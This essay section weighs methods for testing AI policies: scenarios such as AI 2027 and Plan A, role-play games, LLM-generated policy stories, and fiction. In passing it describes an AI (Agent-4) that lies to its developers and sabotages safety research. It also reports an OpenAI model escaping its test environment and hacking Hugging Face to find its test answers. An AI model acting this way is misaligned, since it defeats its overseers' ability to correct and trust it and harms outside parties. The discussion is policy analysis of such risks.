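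A pause might be possible without any of this. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty signed today would probably shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on. If so, verification technology matters mostly because it makes a pause cheaper, and the story's original order of events was possible but expensive.

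Better verification tools may not be enough either. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out, the numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. Inspections were also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't ban underground tests. With AI, too, each extra check could reveal secrets that a government wants to keep. A writer who adds a crash programme to build the missing tools still has to explain why each government would let the other use them.

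### Liability law inside *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project also tests strict liability, a popular proposal that it thinks misses the main problem. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Suppose Congress had applied this rule to AI developers in 2026, and events then followed *AI 2027*.

The liability law might prevent some risky public releases early in the story. But by September 2027, OpenBrain has to choose between possibly losing control of Agent-4 and giving up its lead to China. The group doesn't see the law saving anyone at any point in the story.

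Liability works by making a company expect to pay for the damage it causes. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody can sue after Consensus-1 has killed nearly everyone. Executives who believe that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe may also decide that preventing it is worth a lawsuit.

Supporters of liability can reply that they never meant it to stop an arms race or fix a misaligned AI. They may mainly worry about criminals misusing AI, in which case the courts would still be there to make the developer pay, or they may see liability as one useful measure among many. The group accepts both replies and says its method is most useful for "grand plan" proposals. It criticizes people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still suggest liability.

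For smaller measures, the group has a gentler test, in which the writer describes the future they expect, adds the measure, and sees what changes. If the ending stays the same, the writer looks for a future in which the measure would matter, then asks how likely that future is and how much they had to distort the story to get there.

Liability does surprisingly well on this test, even in *AI 2027*. The Oversight Committee includes company executives and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If the fear of lawsuits changed two votes, the committee would choose the slowdown. But anything else that changed two votes would have the same effect, so the close vote makes almost any policy look potentially decisive. Whether liability matters therefore depends on how close such a decision would really be, and readers can't learn that from the plot.

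### Letting other people choose the moves

A lone writer decides how a policy's opponents respond to it, whereas in a tabletop exercise other people play the opponents and try to win. The AI Futures Project thinks this is why its exercises produce scenarios that are roughly in equilibrium.

Intelligence Rising, another AI role-play, has a longer record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. In the basic design, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two actions of any kind and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can also keep their moves secret. A facilitator then works out the results of all the moves together, using scores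 for each team's money and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

The players often did things that a hopeful story about a treaty might leave out. They constantly stole one another's AI models and research secrets. Companies told governments that safety came first, then often neglected it in private. Even when teams had agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. When a race split the world into two blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

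A lone writer controls both the opponents' choices and the results. In Intelligence Rising, the players make the choices, but the facilitator still has a lot of power because they decide the results, such as whether a raid succeeds or how safe a new AI system turns out to be. The game's designers also wrote its conditions for winning and losing, which influence what players try to do.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions, and wrote about what they learned. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and none of the in-person sessions took place in China. At least 39 sessions included people working in or training for AI development or governance, which makes the players' moves better informed but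 probably also more alike.

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of ways to imagine the future of AI, Avin (2024) warns that role-play depends strongly on the participants' expertise and the facilitator's skill. The sessions are therefore a poor source of probabilities. If an agreement collapsed in thirty games out of forty, that wouldn't mean the real chance of collapse was 75 per cent. But even one session can reveal a way of cheating that the treaty's author had missed.

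### Asking a language model to write the stories

Role-play takes hours of experts' time. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos tried a much less demanding method, having GPT-4 write the stories and ordinary people rate them.

They began with a list of 50 harms that generative AI might do to news and public information. GPT-4 wrote three short stories about each harm, set in the United States in 2029. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency rules for AI, and told it to rewrite each story as if the law were in force. They dropped the harms that GPT-4 couldn't portray properly. It failed to produce relevant stories about discrimination, for example, possibly because its developers had trained it to avoid the subject. That left 39 harms and 117 pairs of stories.

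Six people from a pool of 234 Americans rated each pair. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average severity of the harm was 3.66 in the original stories, and it fell by 0.38 when the law was in force. The estimated number of people affected fell by 0.23. Harms to workers became 0.63 less severe, but harms to education, security and social cohesion did not change significantly. "Media fatigue" got slightly worse, perhaps because labels on AI-generated news give people more to read, though this result could easily be due to chance.

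These ratings measure what people think of GPT-4's idea of the law. In one story, an invented scandal forces a politician out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article about the scandal carries an "AI-generated" label, and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. Real readers might scroll past the label, and scenario scrutiny is supposed to catch optimistic assumptions like this. The study also didn't have GPT-4 rewrite the stories around a useless law for comparison, so part of the improvement may come from telling it that there was a law at all. But GPT-4 made the law work better against some problems than others, which suggests that it was doing more than adding happy endings.

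Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, extended the method from one law to huge numbers of possible policies. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation alone. Each could be in or out of a package, which makes 2³¹, or about two billion, packages. The researchers scored a package roughly like this:

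score = α × (reduction in harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each consideration counts. A language model rewrote the stories for each package and rated the harm, because there were too many stories for people to read. The search used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random packages, combines the ones that score well, makes a few random changes, and repeats.

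When only harm counted, the best packages contained about 11 measures and reduced severity by 1.76 points. They often included measures that the researchers had judged illegal or technically impossible. When harm, cost and public support counted equally, the best packages usually contained a single measure and still reduced severity by 1.28 points, about half a point less than the larger packages.

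The ratings warrant some caution. The model's severity scores correlated at 0.79 with the average human score on the stories used for testing, but individual people in the earlier study's data barely agreed with one another (their reliability score was 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement). The model was therefore predicting an average opinion on questions that divide people. A search for the highest score will also tend to pick packages for which the model happened to write an unusually cheerful story. The original stories average 342 words, which leaves little room to show a company finding a loophole and a regulator closing it.

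Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived harm and want the method to show policymakers where to look more closely. That seems about right, because the method finds neglected options quickly but doesn't test how an opponent would defeat them.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a newer system of the same name, which has a different purpose. Four AI agents help a participant write a story about how a policy risk could affect their own life. One invents a believable beginning, one predicts the consequences, one turns them into a plot, and one suggests the next few words. The design draws on research into narrative transportation, a reader's absorption in a story, which tends to make readers argue less with what the story claims. Absorption may help people care about a distant risk, but someone testing a policy needs to keep questioning the story.

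### What a success story proves

The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. A client shouldn't hire every builder who has a blueprint, but can reasonably turn away those who don't. Similarly, a policy needs a plausible success story, but having one isn't enough to justify adopting it.

An example with invented numbers shows why failure tells a reader more than success. Suppose half of all proposals are good. Authors can write a plausible success story for 90 per cent of the good ones, but also for 60 per cent of the bad ones, because they control the plot. Then

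P(good if the story works) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

P(good if the story fails) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.20

Writing a plausible scenario in which the policy works raises confidence in it from 50 to 60 per cent, and failing to write one lowers it to 20. Success means less when the writer is good at making bad plans look plausible. A good policy may not strictly need such a scenario, since it can help in ways its author never imagined.

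Plan A assumes the political change on which its policy depends. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a stress test can't simply stipulate that change. He also notes that the team's own analysis estimates about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The main story follows a future in which neither happens. It can still test what would happen after a deal, but not whether governments would make one.

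A reader of the AI Futures Project's post also argued that every concrete story depends on the unstated assumption that someone is allowed to make each decision and that others will obey. If no one has the legitimate power to order a pause, describing the pause in more detail won't help. A writer could usefully add this check to the method by naming the law or office behind every order in the plot.

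Another reader thought the equilibrium test was useless for leaders such as Donald Trump, whose tariffs and shifting export controls don't seem to follow any national interest. The reader argued that a televised insult from Xi Jinping could easily change America's policy without changing its incentives. The reply was that using the test doesn't require believing the world is in equilibrium. It counts against a plan if it works only when a major actor goes against its incentives, unless the author can show why the actor would probably behave that way.

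This answers only half of the objection. A plan that is safe among sensible leaders may still fail after an insult, so the writer should also try the story with a leader who is proud, distracted or badly advised. Role-play may not produce such a leader. The Intelligence Rising facilitators found that even American players had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

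The AI Futures Project lists several drawbacks of scenarios. A scenario doesn't show which parts the writers are sure of, since it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Readers may argue over details that don't matter, and busy officials may not have time to read it. Being specific can also make the writers more confident while they remain confused about whatever they skipped. The group argues that abstract arguments leave even more confusion, which is plausible, but it gives no evidence beyond its own experience.

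Outside critics are probably the best remedy, and a detailed plan gives them more to work with. Larsen credits Tom Davidson with noticing that Plan A accumulates "dry tinder": the world keeps building computing power that the deal bars anyone from using for full-speed AI research. If the deal broke down, companies or governments could quickly redirect all of it and set off an intelligence explosion. Larsen now wants someone to write a version that limits the computing power instead. Davidson would probably have missed this flaw if the plan had only called for international cooperation.

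### Trying the policy in other futures

The group thinks the biggest danger may be anchoring on one scenario, because even its best guess about the future might not be very likely. A policy that works in one story can be useless or harmful in the next, which is why the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers its five scenarios as a set for testing policies. A rough comparison, using debatable judgements about four policies in three possible futures, shows how much the choice of story matters:

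| Policy | A race to superintelligence, as in *AI 2027* | AI progress stalls | Criminals misuse AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Too weak to stop the race | Makes companies pay for ordinary harms | Gives developers a reason to add safeguards |
| US–China pause | Buys time to work on alignment | Costs a lot and prevents little | Doesn't remove systems that criminals already have |
| Retraining workers | Fails if AI can do the new jobs too | Helps people move to jobs that AI can't do | Makes no difference |
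| Research on verification | Makes a pause cheaper and easier to enforce | Wastes a modest amount of money | Helps very little |

A reader would drop liability after seeing only the first column, or the pause after seeing only the second. Verification research is never the best policy in the last two columns, but it never does much damage, so a government that doesn't know which future it is in could reasonably start with it. The pause is a harder decision because it could be the most valuable policy in the table or the most wasteful, depending on how likely the race is. Writing another story in which the pause succeeds won't help estimate that probability.

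## The objection that scenarios offer no practical path

Anyone who wants to test a policy against a story needs a policy to start with, and *AI 2027* didn't offer one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, counts this among the strong criticisms of the scenario. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. A text guides action only if it names someone who could act, something they are able to do, and a reason to expect that doing it would help.
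2. *AI 2027* describes a disaster and a last-minute rescue but supplies none of these.
3. So *AI 2027* guides nobody.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are too strong.

### What a warning leaves to the reader

A sign reading "Thin ice" names nobody and contains no instructions, but it still guides skaters because they already know how to stay off a pond. A text can therefore leave out the actor, the act or the reason if its readers can fill in what is missing.

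Some readers of *AI 2027* can act on what they learn from it. A researcher whose company is considering neuralese learns why keeping the AI's reasoning in English might be worth a loss of speed, but a schoolteacher who finishes the race ending learns only that a fictional committee should have voted differently, which is not something a schoolteacher can act on.

Taken literally, the claim that *AI 2027* lacks all three elements is false. The Oversight Committee could act, it could stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4, and it had an excellent reason to do so. But the choice comes very late and depends on a lot of luck. After the vote in October 2027, researchers have about six months to get from a lying AI to an aligned superintelligence. Kokotajlo, the lead author, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026) that a few months would probably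 not be enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AIs. Anyone who used the slowdown ending as a manual would therefore be relying on a timeline that he thinks is probably too short.

A narrower objection still holds. *AI 2027* helps a few insiders with a few decisions, but it gave most readers, including most politicians, no action to take in 2025.

### Getting a problem onto the agenda

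The main reply is that somebody has to raise a problem before anyone will work on it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop fairly separately, and that governments make large changes when the three come together, which usually lasts only a short time. On this view, a story that makes officials worry about AI is useful even if the proposals come from somebody else.

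Officials and AI companies are paying more attention now. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the letter, which he found very encouraging. He didn't credit *AI 2027* with it, and that month's accidents explain it at least as well. An OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test.

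Raising the alarm without a proposal is also risky, because frightened people may accept whatever proposal they are first offered. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post for *Plan A* expects the candidate with the simplest answer to win a presidential campaign about AI. The commenter thinks that answer would be a government takeover of the AI companies, and points out that America once banned alcohol. *AI 2027* warns about too much power in too few hands, so a takeover would be a bad result for its authors. They published their own proposal, *Plan A*, fifteen months after *AI 2027*.

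### Fear with nothing to do

The agenda reply assumes that worried people will look for a solution. They might instead give up or decide that the threat is exaggerated. The psychologist Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that people who hear a frightening message judge both the threat and their own ability to deal with it. They try to control the danger if they think they can deal with it, and otherwise they control their fear, for instance by avoiding the subject. Psychologists use the term "efficacy" for the belief that an action is possible and would help.

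In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also got a map showing the campus health centre and were asked to plan when they would go. About 28 per cent of these students went for a vaccination, compared with 3 per cent of those given only a booklet. Students given the more frightening booklets were no more likely to go. Instructions without any frightening booklet didn't work either, so the students seem to have needed both.

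Later reviews disagree about how well fear works on its own. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined studies of more than 27,000 people. They found that frightening messages had some effect on their own and about twice as much when they also told people what would help. They found no conditions in which the messages backfired. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, looked only at the few experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. They found that a stronger threat changed what people did only if they felt able to act.

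The research shows that a frightening story would probably do more if it offered a solution, but not that a story without one is useless. Most of these studies are also about health, where frightened people can protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated. Individuals can't protect themselves from a misaligned superintelligence in this way, so readers of *AI 2027* would have to believe that many people acting together could change what governments do.

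### A dead dog and a letter from 2050

Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, tested whether a story can create that belief. They recruited about 6,000 Americans who thought that humans cause climate change but didn't know that their government had recently made progress on it. At the start, only 18 per cent agreed at least somewhat that the government responds when citizens push for policies on issues like climate change.

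Some participants watched a video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. Others watched the same video and then a five-minute cartoon, and a control group got only background facts about the climate. The researchers wrote the cartoon themselves and had it made for about $11,000. In it, a young woman called Annie loses her dog, Gilbert, in a heatwave. She is angry and hopeless until she meets an old man who is organising a march. She recruits people for it, thousands turn up, a television interview spreads the news, and the government eventually passes a climate law.

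Learning about the real law raised belief in the power of citizens by 0.07 standard deviations, and the cartoon added another 0.51. If the answers follow a bell curve, the information would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, and the cartoon's added effect alone would move that person to about the 70th. One to four days later, in a survey that participants didn't know was connected, the cartoon's effect was still 0.2 standard deviations.

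The cartoon also changed what some people did. Participants could give away part of a possible $80 bonus, and those who had seen it gave $2.88 (19 per cent) more to climate groups. They were also 54 per cent more likely to click on a map of climate marches. But the researchers found no effect on whether people took steps to email Congress. The cartoon seems to have been best at promoting the act that Annie performs.

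Good news alone may have made people complacent. The video about the law left them happier and more peaceful, and slightly less keen for the government to do more. The cartoon made them sadder and angrier, but also less anxious and much more motivated. This supports the critics of *AI 2027*, since a story in which someone acts and succeeds motivated people far more than a report of a real success.

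The study by Page and colleagues should also worry scenario writers. The researchers invented Annie's march, so it isn't evidence that Congress responds to marches. Participants became more confident in protest without learning much about whether it works, and a story about a successful treaty could have the same effect on confidence in treaties. All the participants also already accepted the cause of the problem, whereas many people who hear about superintelligence don't believe it's coming.

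Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. They showed American parents two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some parents read a dry report, some read letters from an invented stranger living in 2050, and some read letters that GPT-4 wrote in the voice of their own child as an adult, using the child's name and details.

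The letters made parents feel more sympathy for people in 2050 but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to a tree-planting charity. A letter from one's own child did no better than a letter from a stranger. Parents who read the stranger's letters rated the good future 0.42 points less likely on a seven-point scale than parents who read the report, and those who read their child's letters rated it 0.30 points less likely. Parents who thought the good future was more likely also tended to support the policies more, so by making that future seem less likely, the letters may have offset some of the support gained through sympathy.

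Powdthavee and colleagues suspect that putting contrasting futures in one message makes the good one seem out of reach. If so, *AI 2027*, which does the same, could have this effect. But the dry report described both futures too, so the contrast can't be the whole explanation. Either the vivid telling contributed or the groups differed to begin with. The main analysis included only the 1,654 parents who read both futures, about two-thirds of those who passed the quality checks, and noticeably more of them came from the report group than from either letter group. The researchers also hadn't planned the analysis of likelihood in advance, so the result suggests a possible problem but doesn't establish one.

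The cartoon shows someone achieving something, while the letters mostly describe how things turned out. That difference is consistent with the objection, but the two experiments, neither of which was about AI, also differed in their audiences, questions and use of music and animation.

### What Plan A adds

*AI 2040: Plan A* is an attempt to describe a practical path. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president offers China a deal. The AI Futures Project wants the deal to prevent a fast intelligence explosion and to stop any one company or country from getting far enough ahead to dominate everyone else.

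The deal begins with chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can tell those factories where to send new ones and post inspectors to check. Most existing chips sit in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, and the governments should be able to trace many of the rest through sales records. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* gives the team's estimate that these methods would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The chips then go into data centres that both countries can inspect.

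Some of these data centres only serve customers. The connections between their chips are slow, which makes them very inefficient for training new models, and Kokotajlo says customers would have about as much privacy as they do now. Research and training happen in other data centres, where companies publish nearly everything except the model weights. Inspectors can then see whether anyone is breaking the rules, and outside scientists can debate whether a new training method is safe. Publication also makes it much harder for a company to give a popular chatbot a secret political agenda. Rivals can copy what they read. The team wants this because it expects dozens of companies in several countries to catch up.

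The team proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address the "dry tinder" of new chips that piles up during the deal. Each country gets a kill switch for the other's new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that countries might otherwise fire missiles at each other's data centres, and he wants a way to destroy the chips that is less likely to start a world war.

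AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, when it matches the best human experts in almost every field. The two governments then hold it at that level for several years while large numbers of these AIs, under heavy guard, work on alignment. This is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. The economy roughly doubles every year, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, and the government shares out the new wealth as a citizen's dividend. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent.

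Each of the team's five plans has its own main difficulty:

| Plan | What the president does | Why it might help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to go slowly | Buys about ten years | Both governments have to agree, and keep agreeing |
| B | Slows down a little and sabotages Chinese AI | Buys more time than America's lead alone | Could start a war |
| C | Gives up part of America's lead to work on safety | Buys a few months | The whole lead is only about six months |
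| D | Lets companies race | Keeps America ahead | Leaves no time to fix a misaligned AI |
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut everything down | Stops the danger at once | The team thinks it would be unstable and hard to sell |

Plan A names who should act and what they should do, and argues at length that this would help. It is less clear about what anyone except a president should do. 80,000 Hours lists some smaller jobs. Engineers can build devices for checking what a data centre is doing. People in policy can press for chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers, and limits on the share of computing power a company can use for research, such as 20 per cent, with the rest serving customers. Those steps are practical, but few readers will find them in the story itself.

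### A path that nobody may take

Critics of *AI 2027* complained that it offered no practical path. *Plan A* does describe one, but many of its critics complain that governments will never follow it. Its authors aren't very hopeful either. Friedman reports that individual authors gave it a 3 to 15 per cent chance, while 80,000 Hours' summary gives 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it.

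Friedman's best argument is that a shared danger doesn't settle who gets what. *Plan A* makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to American research and time to catch up, the terms Washington would find hardest to accept. If the deal kept America far ahead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections can't solve this problem, because they only show whether the two sides are complying with a deal they have already agreed to.

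A toy example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on fear. Suppose America expects to end up with 70 per cent of the world's AI power if the race continues, and China expects to end up with 40 per cent. They can't both be right, but each will reject a deal that gives it less than it expects. No deal can satisfy both, since 70 and 40 add up to 110. Now suppose both believe the race has a probability d of destroying everything. Each would settle for a smaller share of a safe world, and a deal becomes possible when

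110 × (1 − d) ≤ 100

which means that d has to be at least 9 per cent. If the deal itself has a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the right-hand side falls to 85, and d has to be at least 23 per cent.

Kokotajlo thinks losing control of AI is more likely than not if the race continues, so he sees plenty of room for a bargain, but a president who puts the danger at 5 per cent would see none. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control. They would then demand more than 40 per cent, and the danger would have to be even greater to leave room for a bargain.

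He also doubts that either government could carry out its side. America would need to direct private companies as firmly as China does, although Congress, the courts and the states could obstruct this. China would need to be as open to auditors as America is. Canada and Mongolia would also have to want the data centres. One reader Mowshowitz quotes can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of them.

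*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the agreement in the story lacks a good way to settle disputes. In the story, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but the Americans want to ban it. The president and Xi Jinping yell at each other, make threats, and eventually agree on a ban. The essay points out that countries usually sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way. Neither country would want to give its rival a switch that could wreck its own economy without knowing what steps would come before the switch was used.

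One of the plan's authors replied beneath the essay that the team had debated how much structure to include. The author thinks openness and the mutual threat would be an improvement even if countries had to improvise in each dispute, and offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. That may well be true once the deal exists, but it doesn't give a nervous government much reason to sign.

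Another serious problem is whether anyone would use the kill switches, since governments might have little time to decide. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and 100 times as much again by 2040. It assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo's guess on Lawfare was a factor of three rather than five, which gives about forty days in 2033 and four or five days in 2040.

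In a nuclear stand-off, each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Under the plan, the same fear could stop a country from acting when it needs to. If America cheated, China would have to destroy America's data centres and expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or America could soon rebuild. By the 2030s, these targets would make up most of the economy in both countries. A president who doubted that misaligned AI was a real threat might prefer to race.

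Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. That would leave less computing power available, and the world could still build more chips later, whereas nobody would want to demolish factories already in use. The drawback is that larger models that reason in English are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in neuralese. Better software is also easier for secret projects to steal than a data centre is. Forethought is still sympathetic to Plan A overall, and its objection would improve the plan rather than rule it out.

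### Is it worth proposing anyway?

Alexander answers by proposing to have a plan ready for a crisis. He borrows this idea from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in crises and that people then turn to whatever plausible ideas are available. Mowshowitz gives Covid as an example. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted that Donald Trump would soon approve huge unemployment payments, and a few weeks of planning would have been very valuable.

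Covid shows how quickly a government can change what it does at home. It is a much worse precedent for Plan A, the agreement with China, because America and China spent much of the pandemic blaming each other. The Hugging Face incident was also a small test of the idea. Lawfare's host noted that after it, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut his estimate for Plan D, the race, from 30 to 20. Most of the probability he took from Plan D therefore didn't go to Plan A.

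In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander also offers the plan as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that would be as good as Plan A. If not, they should ask for something better. This test helps expose proposals that lead nowhere. But it is unfair to proposals that could pass, because a modest bill with enough votes may do more for safety than an excellent treaty that nobody adopts.

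The remaining reply, from Kokotajlo, is that good advice is worth giving even if nobody is likely to take it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's authors, argues more practically that Plan A would still be useful if governments carried out only part of it, or did it badly. That seems right for inspections and openness, but because of the dry-tinder problem, some parts could be dangerous on their own. If countries shared their research and kept building chips but dropped the kill switches because voters hated them, a collapse of the plan would leave more countries able to race, and all of them able to race faster. Kokotajlo accepts that leaving out the switches would be riskier but thinks Plan A could go ahead without them.

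For someone deciding whether to campaign, the low odds matter less than they seem to. What counts is how much the campaign changes the odds:

benefit of campaigning = change in the chance of adoption × reduction in risk if adopted

If a campaign raised the chance of Plan A from 10 to 10.5 per cent, and Plan A would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points, the campaign would reduce the risk by 0.2 points. If the same effort instead raised the chance of a modest law from 50 to 55 per cent, and the law would cut the risk by 3 points, the reduction would be 0.15 points. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the result. But "it will never happen" is a good objection only if it means that no amount of campaigning could make Plan A more likely.

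### A prescription without a story

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but outlined a law of the more modest kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require leading AI companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing, and let evaluators work inside their offices. It would also let the government block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

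The outline does very well on the actor and the act, since Congress already exists to pass laws and no foreign government has to agree first. Politics is still an obstacle, though a smaller one. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning it would let companies write rules to suit themselves.

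The weaker part is the case that the law would help enough. *AI 2027* offers a way to test this. Suppose the law had been in force when OpenBrain finished Agent-4 in September 2027. The company couldn't have used Agent-4 to design its successor until November or December. In the story, evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research comes out by October, so inspectors could have seen it before the wait ended. A regulator could then have blocked the next stage, rather than leaving the decision to a committee that included the company's own executives.

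But DeepCent is only two months behind. If the law applied only to American companies, a 90-day wait would use up the whole lead, and the regulator would face the same choice that split the committee. The wait would also be too short to solve alignment, if Kokotajlo is right about how hard that is, so people could learn that a model was dangerous without having time to build a safe one.

Kokotajlo, who now favours starting with domestic rules, told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If so, a law like Amodei's would reduce the lead less than the story suggests, and might be a sensible way to begin Plan A. The two men would still disagree about what comes later, because Amodei opposes the kind of pause in Plan A, where governments hold AI at the level of human experts for years, and for longer if nobody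 has solved alignment.

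## What fiction can teach about AI, and what it distorts

Any law or treaty on AI will need support from people who never read policy proposals. Many of them, and some politicians, first encountered the idea of dangerous AI in a film. Journalists have credited films with changing Ronald Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons and computer security, and Joe Biden's on AI.

A scenario has to keep to what could plausibly happen next, whereas a novelist usually gives up likelihood when it conflicts with interest. If the likeliest next event is that a committee postpones its meeting, a scenario writer should include the postponement, but a novelist will probably choose something more dramatic, such as a fire in the building. The difference is one of priorities, since scenario writers also want people to finish reading and careful novelists do research.

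### What readers can learn from invented events

A story can show readers a possibility they had missed. Ed Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, gives an example in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. His centre publishes short stories about the near future and asks experts to respond to them. After reading one by Paolo Bacigalupi, the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that it had shown him a connection in robotics law he had never thought of. Although the story was invented, Calo could check the connection against real law.

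Finn thinks stories are good at anticipating how a technology will be used because they need characters. An inventor can describe a machine without deciding who will pay for it or what happens when someone has an accident with it, but a writer whose characters use the machine has to decide. Writing a policy out as a scenario exposes gaps in much the same way. Fiction doesn't always anticipate well, though. *Star Trek*'s writers gave the crew pocket communicators but, as Finn admits, mostly missed social media and spam.

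Fiction can also show how people's incentives combine. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games breaks into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, wondered whether the military would leave such a computer connected to public telephone lines. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, recounts that they asked Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had helped design software for NORAD's actual computer. Ware told them that the rules forbade it, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. An audience can learn from this that a security rule may fail because the people it protects find it annoying.

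Third, fiction can give readers a sense of what a situation is like from the inside. *AI Fables*, a forum post about what fiction on AI risk should try to convey, distinguishes understanding an idea from having an intuition for it. Someone can agree that an AI's mind would be alien and still expect it to behave like a person, until a story makes the strangeness vivid. One commenter wants a story about somebody who works on a threat to the whole world but spends most days among people who aren't worried about it and find the work a bit weird. Such a story could help people cope with that experience in a way that a report describing it might not.

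Another commenter posted a scene from *Soul Bound*, a novel serialised online, in which a singer called Kafana practises making wishes. When she asks a spiteful genie for a tasty sausage, the genie sends it through her head. After several more disasters, she tells the genie to read her mind and do whatever would please her if she understood all the effects, which works. A friendlier and far more powerful genie then offers her a single wish that nobody can take back. She gets cages of people on drug drips when she asks for the greatest possible human happiness, and wars when she asks for freedom.

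The scene is a fair argument against thinking that a clear instruction is always enough, because readers can check the loophole in the wording for themselves. It doesn't show whether a trained AI would look for loopholes. One commenter, who had once written similar stories, now thinks they mislead because they assume that people can give a superintelligence a wish at all. The commenter argues that with today's training methods, nobody can reliably make it want any particular thing. Someone else replied that learning to word the wish still matters. It would matter if people solved the problem of reliably giving an AI a goal, but a reader who knows only the genie story may not realise that this problem exists.

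### Why invented events aren't evidence

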